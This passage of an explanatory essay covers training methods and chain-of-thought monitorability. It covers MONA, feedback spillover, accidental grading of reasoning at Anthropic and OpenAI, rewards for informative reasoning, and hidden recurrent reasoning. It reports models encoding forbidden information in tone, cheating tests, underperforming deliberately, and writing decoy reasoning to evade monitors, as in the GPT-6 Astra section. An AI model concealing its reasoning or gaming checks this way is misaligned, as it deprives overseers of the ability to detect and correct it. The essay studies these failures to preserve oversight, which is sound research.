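The overseer approves an action based on how useful they predict it will be, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see their merit in advance. Uesato and colleagues had similarly argued in 2022 that if users rate each of an assistant's actions separately, training doesn't reward the assistant for gradually changing users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

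A step in MONA ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. For an agent that reasons before it acts, we can treat a block of reasoning and the action that follows as one step, so the overseer doesn't have to grade each thought. Training reinforces the reasoning if it leads to an approved action, whatever happens later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on loan applications with Gemini 1.5 Flash. First the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Then the model accepted or rejected the applicant, seeing only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it 100% of the time. A simplified calculation shows what each method rewards:

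| Rewritten application | Monitor's penalty | Right decisions afterwards | Credit, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 70% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nationality hidden in the wording | 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the hidden code by 0.3. Dividing the credit more accurately between the two steps wouldn't help, because the code does raise the chance of a rewarded decision. Under MONA, the two texts receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the code, however long it lasts.

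Both models kept the monitor's average penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinarily trained model nevertheless scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while the MONA model scored about as high as is possible without it. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's stayed about the same. The ordinary model's text conveyed the nationality to the second step through its tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that she had very little disposable income.

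The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In another version, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its success served as the approval for the rewritten text. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone again. Step labels estimated from continuations also reward a step for what happens after it, so although they may assign credit efficiently, they bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

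MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In a coding task, the agent wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and MONA avoided this. But under either method, the agent could still write a program that looked up the expected outputs. It could also try to impress the overseer with actions that only seem useful. MONA removes a reward for multi-step hacks, but they may still occur because a model may have learned them before this training.

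### What MONA gives up

If the overseer doesn't see why a plan is good, an agent trained with MONA can't learn the plan from its results. In the example of the two repairs, an overseer who expects a rewrite to fail 90% of the time will approve of the patch. The agent then stays at a 60% success rate, even though ordinary training could have discovered the rewrite that always works. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

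This loss matters most when the outcome reward is reliable, as it is in Go. In the coding task, where the reward was flawed, the MONA agent earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. So when the reward is flawed, a lower reward may not mean worse performance.

A compromise is to let rewards flow back over a few steps. The researchers tried this in a small grid world, where an agent should push one block into a hole while a camera watches. The episode ends when the camera sees a block go in, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. An agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly when approval was accurate. When approval was noisy, it needed a longer horizon to do well, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks people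 could mostly still detect and correct. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer reliably evaluate. Those agents are also the most likely to find good plans that no overseer would have approved, so MONA may sacrifice the most performance when used on them.

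## When does training make the reasoning less open about what the model does?

A developer who doesn't want a model to write reasoning for show can grade only the output, but this doesn't fully protect the reasoning.

Suppose the repair agent submits a short note with each repair. A judge reads the note and takes off a point if it mentions a shortcut, such as attempt B's extra day for one particular February. The company wants fewer shortcuts, but the agent can also avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the note. Someone reading the agent's reasoning could still discover the shortcut if it were mentioned there. But the agent might stop mentioning it in the reasoning too. This is called feedback spillover, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described it as a possibility.

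### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues traced this effect to two causes in 2025 and measured it in small models. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the reasoning and $a$ the output. The reward is the sum of $R_{\text{task}}$, for solving the problem, and $R_{\text{judge}}$, for how the output looks. Both depend only on the output, but the policy gradient multiplies the reasoning by the same total:

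$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{judge}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{judge}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y)\big].$$

The first way this happens is through the term $R_{\text{judge}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which reinforces reasoning that makes a favoured output more likely. Suppose the agent always takes the shortcut and mentions it in half of its traces. The note mentions the shortcut in 80% of cases when the trace does, and in 20% when the trace doesn't. The average penalties are then 0.8 and 0.2, so traces that mention the shortcut get an average advantage of −0.3 and the others get +0.3. Training therefore makes the agent's reasoning less open, even though the judge never reads it.

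This pressure fades once the agent learns to keep the shortcut out of its notes even when its reasoning mentions it, because reasoning that mentions the shortcut then earns the same reward as reasoning that doesn't. But nothing trains the agent to mention the shortcut again, so its reasoning can stay less open.

The second route is through shared weights. An update of size $\eta$ on the output $a$ changes the log-probability of any trace $y'$ by approximately

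$$\eta\,(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{judge}})\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x).$$

The product of the two gradients is positive when the same change to the weights makes both texts more likely. This is plausible when a note and a reasoning trace share a phrase. An agent that learns to avoid the phrase in its notes may therefore also avoid it in its reasoning, even if the reasoning doesn't influence the notes.

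Each route has its own remedy. For shared weights, developers can train two separate models, one to write the reasoning and one to write the output, an idea from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that goes by the name *mind and face*. An update to one model then can't change the other. For the first route, Drori and colleagues propose *reward targeting*, which removes the judge's reward from the reasoning term:

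$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+(R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{judge}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y)\big].$$

In the example, traces that mention the shortcut and traces that don't now receive the same reward, but the note still loses a point for mentioning it. Reward targeting requires a reward with separate parts. If a learned judge gives a single score for both correctness and tone, there is no obvious part to remove.

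### How much of the reasoning changed?

In preliminary experiments, the team trained Qwen3-4B on logic puzzles about objects that set off a detector, and penalised the word "detector" in the output. In some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning. One reader suggested that this happens because writing a word makes a language model more likely to write it again, so the easiest way to keep it out of the output is to avoid it everywhere. The researchers agreed and said this is the first of the two routes. Two separate models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot from run to run.

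The later experiments used three tasks:

- In a terminal task, Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a puzzle. The researchers randomised the answer, so the only reliable way to get it was to read it from the script that checks it. They penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier" (their name for the script) or, in separate runs, outputs in which a judge model found a mention of reading it.
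- In an algebra task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty was for writing out the full expanded derivative in the output.
- In a quiz with random answers, Qwen3-4B got a hint that gave the answer away, and lost reward if its output mentioned the hint.

The researchers then applied the same check to the reasoning but never trained on the result. The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The training reward combines the task reward and the penalty, and "found" is how often the check found the penalised content in the reasoning.

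| Task | Penalty alone, reward | Penalty alone, found | Both remedies, reward | Both remedies, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, penalised word | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 85% |
| Terminal, judge model | 0.45 | 6% | 0.53 | 21% |
| Algebra | high | near 0% | 1.0 | 26% |
| Quiz with hints | high | low | near 0 | about as often as with no penalty |

The penalty alone made the reasoning less open in both terminal experiments and in the quiz. Openness could not fall as far in the second terminal experiment, because even without any penalty the check found a mention in only 17% of traces.

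Another reader pointed out that the algebra result differs from the others. In the other tasks, the model must have used the script or the hint to get the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention it has left something out. In algebra, the check is for the expansion itself, and if the trace doesn't include it, the model may have found the factors another way. Drori and colleagues accepted this, and treat the task as showing that a penalty on outputs can greatly change the reasoning, not that the model concealed anything.

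The two remedies together worked well in the terminal and algebra tasks. In the quiz, they kept the hint in the reasoning, but the training reward fell almost to zero. The model may have given wrong answers, right answers that still mentioned the hint, or both. Each remedy alone also lowered the reward in the quiz. The remedies therefore can't yet be a standard part of training.

The effect would be less worrying if it had taken a long search to find. The researchers say that the word penalties they reported were the first they tried, and that they adjusted only the prompt for the judge model. In the preliminary work, runs with the judge's penalty solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks than runs without it, which might suggest that leaving things out of the reasoning hurts performance, but those runs lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the model solved 87% of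 tasks, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and the score on the check of its reasoning fell to 0.05.

These models are small and the tasks are artificial. The effect may reach beyond the training tasks, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which the model also became less open on tasks it hadn't seen.

In all of these tasks, the model didn't need the text that disappeared. A model can copy an answer without writing that it is doing so. Drori and colleagues say their results are therefore consistent with earlier findings that reasoning stays open when the model needs it to complete the task.

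### When a reward on the wording conflicts with the work

Some developers reward the reasoning itself, as DeepSeek did to keep it in one language. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to predict, before any training, which of these rewards will make the reasoning less open. They split the total reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. They then ask whether reasoning that scores well on the second part can also describe the work the model must do to score well on the first.

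| Relation between the two rewards | Definition | Example for a coding agent | Predicted effect on openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Text that scores well makes the model do work that also improves the output | A reward for sound steps | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the work accurately | A reward for writing only in capital letters | None |
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the work the output needs | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating is what passes the tests | Declines |

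Process supervision with accurate labels is close to the aligned case. Training a model to write in capital letters is harmless because an agent that plans to cheat can still say so in capitals. DeepSeek's language reward would also count as orthogonal, since a model can describe its work as accurately in one language as in two.

Whether a reward is in conflict depends on both the task and the reward. The penalty for mentioning cheating creates a conflict only if the agent can't pass the tests honestly. A penalty on length creates one only if there isn't enough room to state the necessary work clearly.

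Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions on two tasks. In one, a model wrote code with a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets someone in later, and a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning, looked for signs of this. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The researchers tried different pairs of rewards, both in ordinary reinforcement learning and in a version where the model learns within its prompt without changing its weights. When the rewards conflicted, as with a length penalty in the coin task, the monitor became much less able to tell what the model was doing. With orthogonal and aligned rewards, the reasoning stayed open.

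Conflicting rewards were also consistently harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to current models' strong tendency to reason openly in ordinary language, which training has to overcome first. This would help explain why results are mixed. When models were trained against a monitor that reads their reasoning, some kept misbehaving while their reasoning became less informative, and others went on reasoning openly.

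The framework starts from models whose reasoning is already open, and it deals mainly with work that the model does in the text. A penalty on outputs can make the reasoning less open through feedback spillover. Read literally, the framework implies that such a penalty should do no harm, because it classifies rewards by the text they score and this one doesn't score the reasoning. One way to combine the two ideas is to treat spillover as an unplanned reward on the wording of the reasoning and ask whether that reward conflicts with the work. In the terminal task it did, because the model had to read the checking script and the pressure was against mentioning it. The mentions still disappeared after little training, presumably because copying an answer takes almost no written working. Tracking a long series of coin flips takes much more, so the tendency to reason openly probably gives the most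 protection on tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

In spring 2026, two leading developers disclosed that they had graded reasoning they intended not to grade. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a technical error that gave the code for computing rewards, which sometimes included reward models, access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and later Claude Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes.

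Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed the model's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible. When its researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so in mathematics, at least, it wasn't relying on a private meaning of the words. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That is still low, and nobody can tell whether the error contributed to the rise without a copy of the model trained without the error.

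Anthropic also describes two indirect influences on the reasoning. First, the model initially learned to reason by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models far back in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Second, the model sometimes writes text that resembles its private reasoning in replies to users. Training makes the replies more pleasing, and this may carry over to the reasoning. That would be feedback spillover in a model far larger than the ones Drori and colleagues tested.

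The AI safety group Redwood Research counted this as the latest of three incidents. According to its post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. A separate error exposed the reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. The post's main objection is that later, more dangerous models will need more reliable procedures.

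It also suggests reading 100 random examples of the reward code's input. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that all 100 examples look fine is $0.92^{100}$, or about 0.02%. But if only 0.01% of episodes have it, this check would miss it 99% of the time. Another check is to alter only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error, and a couple of weeks enough to set up a process that catches most such faults.

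The same post praised OpenAI for apparently not showing its graders the reasoning. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors automatically, ran it on past training, and found that some of its graders had seen reasoning too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI asked Redwood Research to comment on a draft of its analysis, which led to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026).

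OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. Its researchers found no measurable difference between the rewards graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. A score for how well monitors can infer the model's behaviour from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The researchers retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got about the same score, but they didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, all but one of which exposed more samples than the error had in any released model. The properties of the reasoning they measured didn't change.

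The reviewer largely agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure had raised. The remaining concern is that these measurements could miss rare effects. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts. That would be about one in 67,000 of all attempts, too few to visibly change the average reward or the monitoring score. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's comparison of graders isn't precise enough to rule this out. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases just because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. Frontier training is also so large that a tiny share of it can exceed an entire typical academic experiment.

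Redwood Research puts the chance of something like this at about 3%. In that case, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was preparing it, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had such goals. The review also notes that its favourable conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI, which left out details such as the total amount of training.

Both Redwood posts suggest that accidental grading may not be the main threat to open reasoning. In the first, one writer guesses that Claude models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training. The writer suspects this happens because Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its replies, so training pressure on the replies also affects the reasoning. The second post warns that this spillover, and training new models on the outputs of old ones,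 could easily matter more than the small amount of grading that OpenAI found. If so, a rule against grading the reasoning is worth keeping but won't be enough by itself.

### Training the reasoning to be informative

Developers could also try to make the reasoning more open by rewarding it whenever a monitor reads it correctly. Earlier attempts at this brought small and inconsistent gains, and they require someone to decide in advance what the monitor should look for. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues) instead rewards reasoning for being informative about the output, whatever the output is.

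The measure is again mutual information, which the RAGEN-2 researchers used to test whether a trace depended on its prompt. Here the prompt stays fixed, and the question is how much the trace reveals about the output. The model makes $n$ attempts at the same prompt, and attempt $i$, with reasoning $y_i$ and output $a_i$, earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|a_i|}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,y_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x,y_k)\Big)\Big],$$

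where $|a_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. Its average probability is 0.275, so the trace makes the output 2.9 times as probable and earns a positive reward. If the output is equally probable after all four traces, the reward is zero. A model that always gives the same output to a prompt therefore earns nothing on that prompt, however clear its reasoning is.

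The method needs no labels for good or bad behaviour and no monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) introduced the reward as an addition to ordinary reinforcement learning, but it also shows that a trace can carry information about the output and still be of no use to a monitor. In the extreme case, a model could earn the reward by inventing a private code that determines its output.

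To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the probabilities of outputs *after a given trace* may move from those of the original model. A trace must then lead to roughly the same outputs as before, which makes it harder for the model to develop a new code. The information reward updates only the reasoning tokens and the limit updates only the output tokens, similarly to reward targeting, where each reward updates the part it concerns. They treat all rewards above the 75th percentile in each group as equal so that training concentrates on the least informative traces.

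The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less open in different ways. The first was gpt-oss-120b after training with a length penalty. A judge model scored how complete and readable its reasoning was on graduate-level science questions, using a scale from 0 to 4, and the score had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48. Repair training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the token savings. The gain was almost the same when two other models did the judging. On AIME mathematics problems, which the repair training didn't include, it recovered only 24% of the loss. For this model, rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well as repair training.

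The second was a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained under pressure from a monitor. It passed the visible tests mostly by cheating, and its reasoning gave little sign of the cheating.

| Coding model | Cheated | Solved the task | Cheating that a monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
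| Repair without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Longer reasoning had little effect here. Without the limit on outputs, a monitor caught more of the cheating but raised five times as many false alarms, and the model solved fewer than half as many tasks. Even after the full repair, the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating.

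The third was a customer-service model that had learned from training documents to deny product defects, with reasoning that made the denials hard to detect. After repair training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

The second and third models behaved better after the repair, although the reward doesn't directly measure good behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the reward can rise. In *revelation*, the model does what it did before and its reasoning shows it. In *replacement*, the model shifts to a different kind of reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The coding model improved mostly by replacement, writing more of the kind of trace that had led to correct programs all along. We can't expect replacement to improve behaviour if the original model has no better kind of reasoning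 to shift to.

The method also helped a model whose reasoning hadn't been damaged. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests and asked monitors to predict, from part of a trace, whether the response would be safe. One monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75% on the first set and by about 5 points on each of the others. On one set the model gave unsafe responses about as often as before, so the better prediction there didn't come from safer behaviour. The traces also got slightly shorter, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

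A model could also earn the reward by copying its output into its reasoning. When the researchers removed the copied answers they could detect and measured again, the gains hardly changed. There is weaker evidence that training made the reasoning affect the answer more. On science questions, the share of an undamaged model's traces with a passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the margins of error overlap.

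A parallel project, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), tests three more training methods. They are meant to produce reasoning that lets a monitor detect the effect of a deliberate change to the prompt, such as an added hint.

Nobody has yet shown that these gains survive further training on outputs, which would bring back feedback spillover. The gains also don't rule out that a model could reason less openly if it had a reason to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a model that generally puts its reasoning into words but can leave information out when instructed to. The method changes what a model tends to write but doesn't remove that ability. It also takes a lot of compute for agents that act over many turns, since it has to score each output after many alternative traces.

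## What happens when the reasoning is no longer written out?

Rewarding informative reasoning works only if there is a trace to score. Some models do part of their reasoning in hidden states instead, which they update several times before they emit anything. A language model with recurrent depth does this before each token, and some game-playing networks do it before each move. With an input $x$ and $K$ updates, the computation is

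$$h_k=f_\theta(h_{k-1},x)\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,K, \qquad\text{then}\qquad a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_K).$$

The network applies the same function $f_\theta$ at every update. The only random step is the last, when it samples the word or move $a$.

### How does a reward reach a step that has no probability?

For written reasoning, the policy gradient has a term for every token of the reasoning as well as for the actions, because the model samples both. A hidden update involves no sampling. The same input and weights always give the same hidden state, so there is no probability to raise or lower, and only the term for the emitted output is left:

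$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_K)\big].$$

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) used an update of this form to train game-playing agents, with a critic to estimate the advantage $A$. The agents update their hidden state several times per move.

The hidden updates still learn, because $h_K$ depends on all of them. *Backpropagation*, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, works back from the output through each update in turn. Apart from a term for the output layer, it gives

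$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h_K)}{\partial h_K}\;\frac{\partial h_K}{\partial h_k}\;\frac{\partial f_\theta(h_{k-1},x)}{\partial\theta}.$$

Each product combines how the final state affects the probability of the output, how a change at update $k$ affects the final state, and how the weights affect that update.

This removes a lot of noise, because hidden updates don't each add a random term to the gradient as sampled tokens do. A hidden update that doesn't affect the output has a gradient of exactly zero in every attempt, whereas a useless token's gradient is zero only on average.

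However, backpropagation computes only how each hidden update affected the probability of the agent's move, not whether the move deserved its reward. If the move succeeded by luck, training still adjusts all the updates to make it more likely. When an agent makes 100 moves before it gets a reward, there is also the usual difficulty of working out which move mattered.

There is also less exploration. A model that writes its reasoning can mention time zones in one attempt at the date repair and leap years in the next, and training can compare the results. A model that reasons only in hidden states does the same computation each time it sees the same input, so the attempts differ only in what it samples at the end. Training can gradually reshape the computation, but it can't try out a different line of thought and see how it goes. (Denoising steps fall in between, because their drafts are lists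 of numbers but the policy adds fresh noise to each one.)

Long chains of updates can also greatly shrink or magnify small changes, because $\partial h_K/\partial h_k$ is a product with one factor for each remaining update. A small change at the first of 50 updates reaches the end at about 0.6% of its size if every later update shrinks it by 10%, and at about 107 times its size if every later update enlarges it by 10%. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models of this kind as fragile and hard to optimise, even with techniques designed to stabilise them. They can also run out of memory at large depths, and the paper cites a report that training one can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size.

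A judge can't read a hidden state directly, so process supervision first needs some way to translate it into a readable form. The KL penalty can keep written reasoning close to the reference model's wording even when no judge reads it, but it does little to constrain hidden reasoning. It compares only the probabilities of emitted tokens, and two networks can produce the same probabilities through quite different hidden computations.

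### A planner inside a puzzle-solving agent

The best-studied case, an agent that plays Sokoban, suggests that hidden computation trained on results need not be a disorganized set of shortcuts.

Guez and colleagues gave their agent a network whose memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The network usually had three layers and updated them three times per move. They gave the agent no model of the game's rules and no planning algorithm, and trained it on rewards from play. After a billion steps of experience, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large conventional network and 84% for an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model. The gap was much wider after 20 million steps, when their agent solved 80%, the conventional network 14% and the simulating agent 21%.

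The agent also solved many more levels when it had extra time to think at the start. This looks like planning, but good habits might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside an agent of the same design, trained on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes.

They guessed that a planning agent would track two things for each square: whether it will later step onto the square, and from which direction, and whether it will push a box off the square, and which way. They trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's memory. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square, yet it predicted the agent's future moves far better than a probe given the board's contents at that square. Such simple probes could hardly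 have worked out the plan themselves.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent first marked out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. The evidence for evaluation consists of examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

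To test the effect of more time, the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra hidden updates while the board stayed the same. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those updates, which means the agent's plan got closer to what it would eventually do while it stood still.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Then they altered the agent's memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

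| Layer altered | Agent's own route, learned pattern | Agent's own route, random pattern | Route of a box, learned pattern | Route of a box, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The learned patterns clearly steered the agent. Random patterns sometimes did too, and their success varied a lot between patterns, so the 56.2% in the first layer is less impressive than it looks.

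Bush and colleagues also tested 50 versions of the agent saved during early training. The better the probes could read the plans in a version, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time to think. So the plans and the ability to use extra time developed together, although no reward depended on either.

This is strong evidence that training on rewards from play can produce organised hidden computation. That computation was easier to find here because the network's memory matched the board square by square, and the researchers could guess in advance which facts a planner would need. They found similar signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but it is still an open question whether a general-purpose agent learns to plan in a general environment. It is much harder to say which facts a probe should look for in a language model repairing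 code.

### Rewarding the loops of a language model

Recurrent depth gives a language model more computation per token without a matching increase in weights. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an existing 1-billion-parameter model by dividing its layers into an input part, a core and an output part, and running the core repeatedly. Further training on ordinary text uses a random number of passes at each step, so the core learns to work at many depths.

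Looping also reduces how much a model needs to write. In the earlier puzzle, a number goes through 1,000 changes in a row. If each layer can do one change, a model with 24 layers must write at least 42 tokens, including the answer. If 16 of those layers form a core that runs eight times, each token gets 136 layers of computation, and eight tokens are enough. Anyone reading the trace would then see every 136th result instead of every 24th.

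Several looped models can already reason in their hidden states, including Ouro (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). But according to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO haven't substantially improved reasoning in these models. *LoopRPT* (2026) attributes this to the methods acting on output tokens, while a looped model's reasoning takes place between them.

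That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient does reach the loops, and the Sokoban agent learned from the same kind of signal. But the Sokoban agent could reason only in its hidden computation, and it trained on one game for hundreds of millions of steps. A pretrained language model can also improve by writing better reasoning, which can vary from attempt to attempt. I suspect training mostly improves the written reasoning because the hidden computation has so little variety to select from.

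One way to address this problem is to reward each hidden step separately, as a method called LSRL does for Huginn, a language model with recurrent depth. After each pass through the model's recurrent core, LSRL decodes the hidden state into text. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, scores the text to give that step its own reward. *Prioritize the Process* cites improvements of 4.27% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.06% on MathQA, a similar benchmark.

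These gains are modest, and the method scores a decoded version of each hidden state rather than the state itself. The output layer was trained to turn finished states into words, so a useful intermediate state might decode into nonsense. Training could also favour states that decode well over states that are useful for the computation, much as rewarding written reasoning can favour text that looks good. Scoring takes a lot of computation, because a 200-token response with 32 passes per token has 6,400 hidden states to decode. *Prioritize the Process* argues for assigning credit inside the hidden computation, without an outside judge.

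### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the question began to apply to frontier models as well as small research models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, and that safety experts were alarmed. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that if the news was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

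OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states plainly that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran some of the tests and OpenAI ran the rest:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Following instructions about the trace (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
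| The same, for traces of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate failures that a monitor caught, when the model had instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The minutes in the first row are a *time horizon*, the length of the problems that a model solves half the time. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The second and third rows measure control over the trace. Typical instructions are to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. In one example, Astra had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and then answered correctly.

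For the last row, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read their reasoning easily detected the deliberate underperformance in Sol but missed most of it in Astra.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability during ordinary use to shorter, less informative traces. Monitoring mostly recovers when Astra writes more, except on a few tests, such as one of destructive actions. Astra also writes less when it is told that it is being monitored. When OpenAI instructed it to attack a planted target, it wrote far fewer reasoning tokens if told that a monitor would read its reasoning but not its actions, and some successful attacks had none. A monitor that could also read the actions caught every attack.

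OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it can solve only with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming task and put the answer in the code. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything always noticed. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that don't need written reasoning.

I'd put the limit somewhat further out, because reasoning can help with a bad plan without revealing it. If the agent repairing the date function lists every February date in the test, the list helps equally with an honest repair and with a shortcut that fits only those dates. The agent has to write the list, but it may be able to choose between the two in a single pass.

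It is unclear how much recurrent depth contributes to this. More computation per token should make it easier for a model to reason without text, but so should a better model of any design. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. Settling the question would require training a second Astra without the loops.

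### What moves reasoning out of the text?

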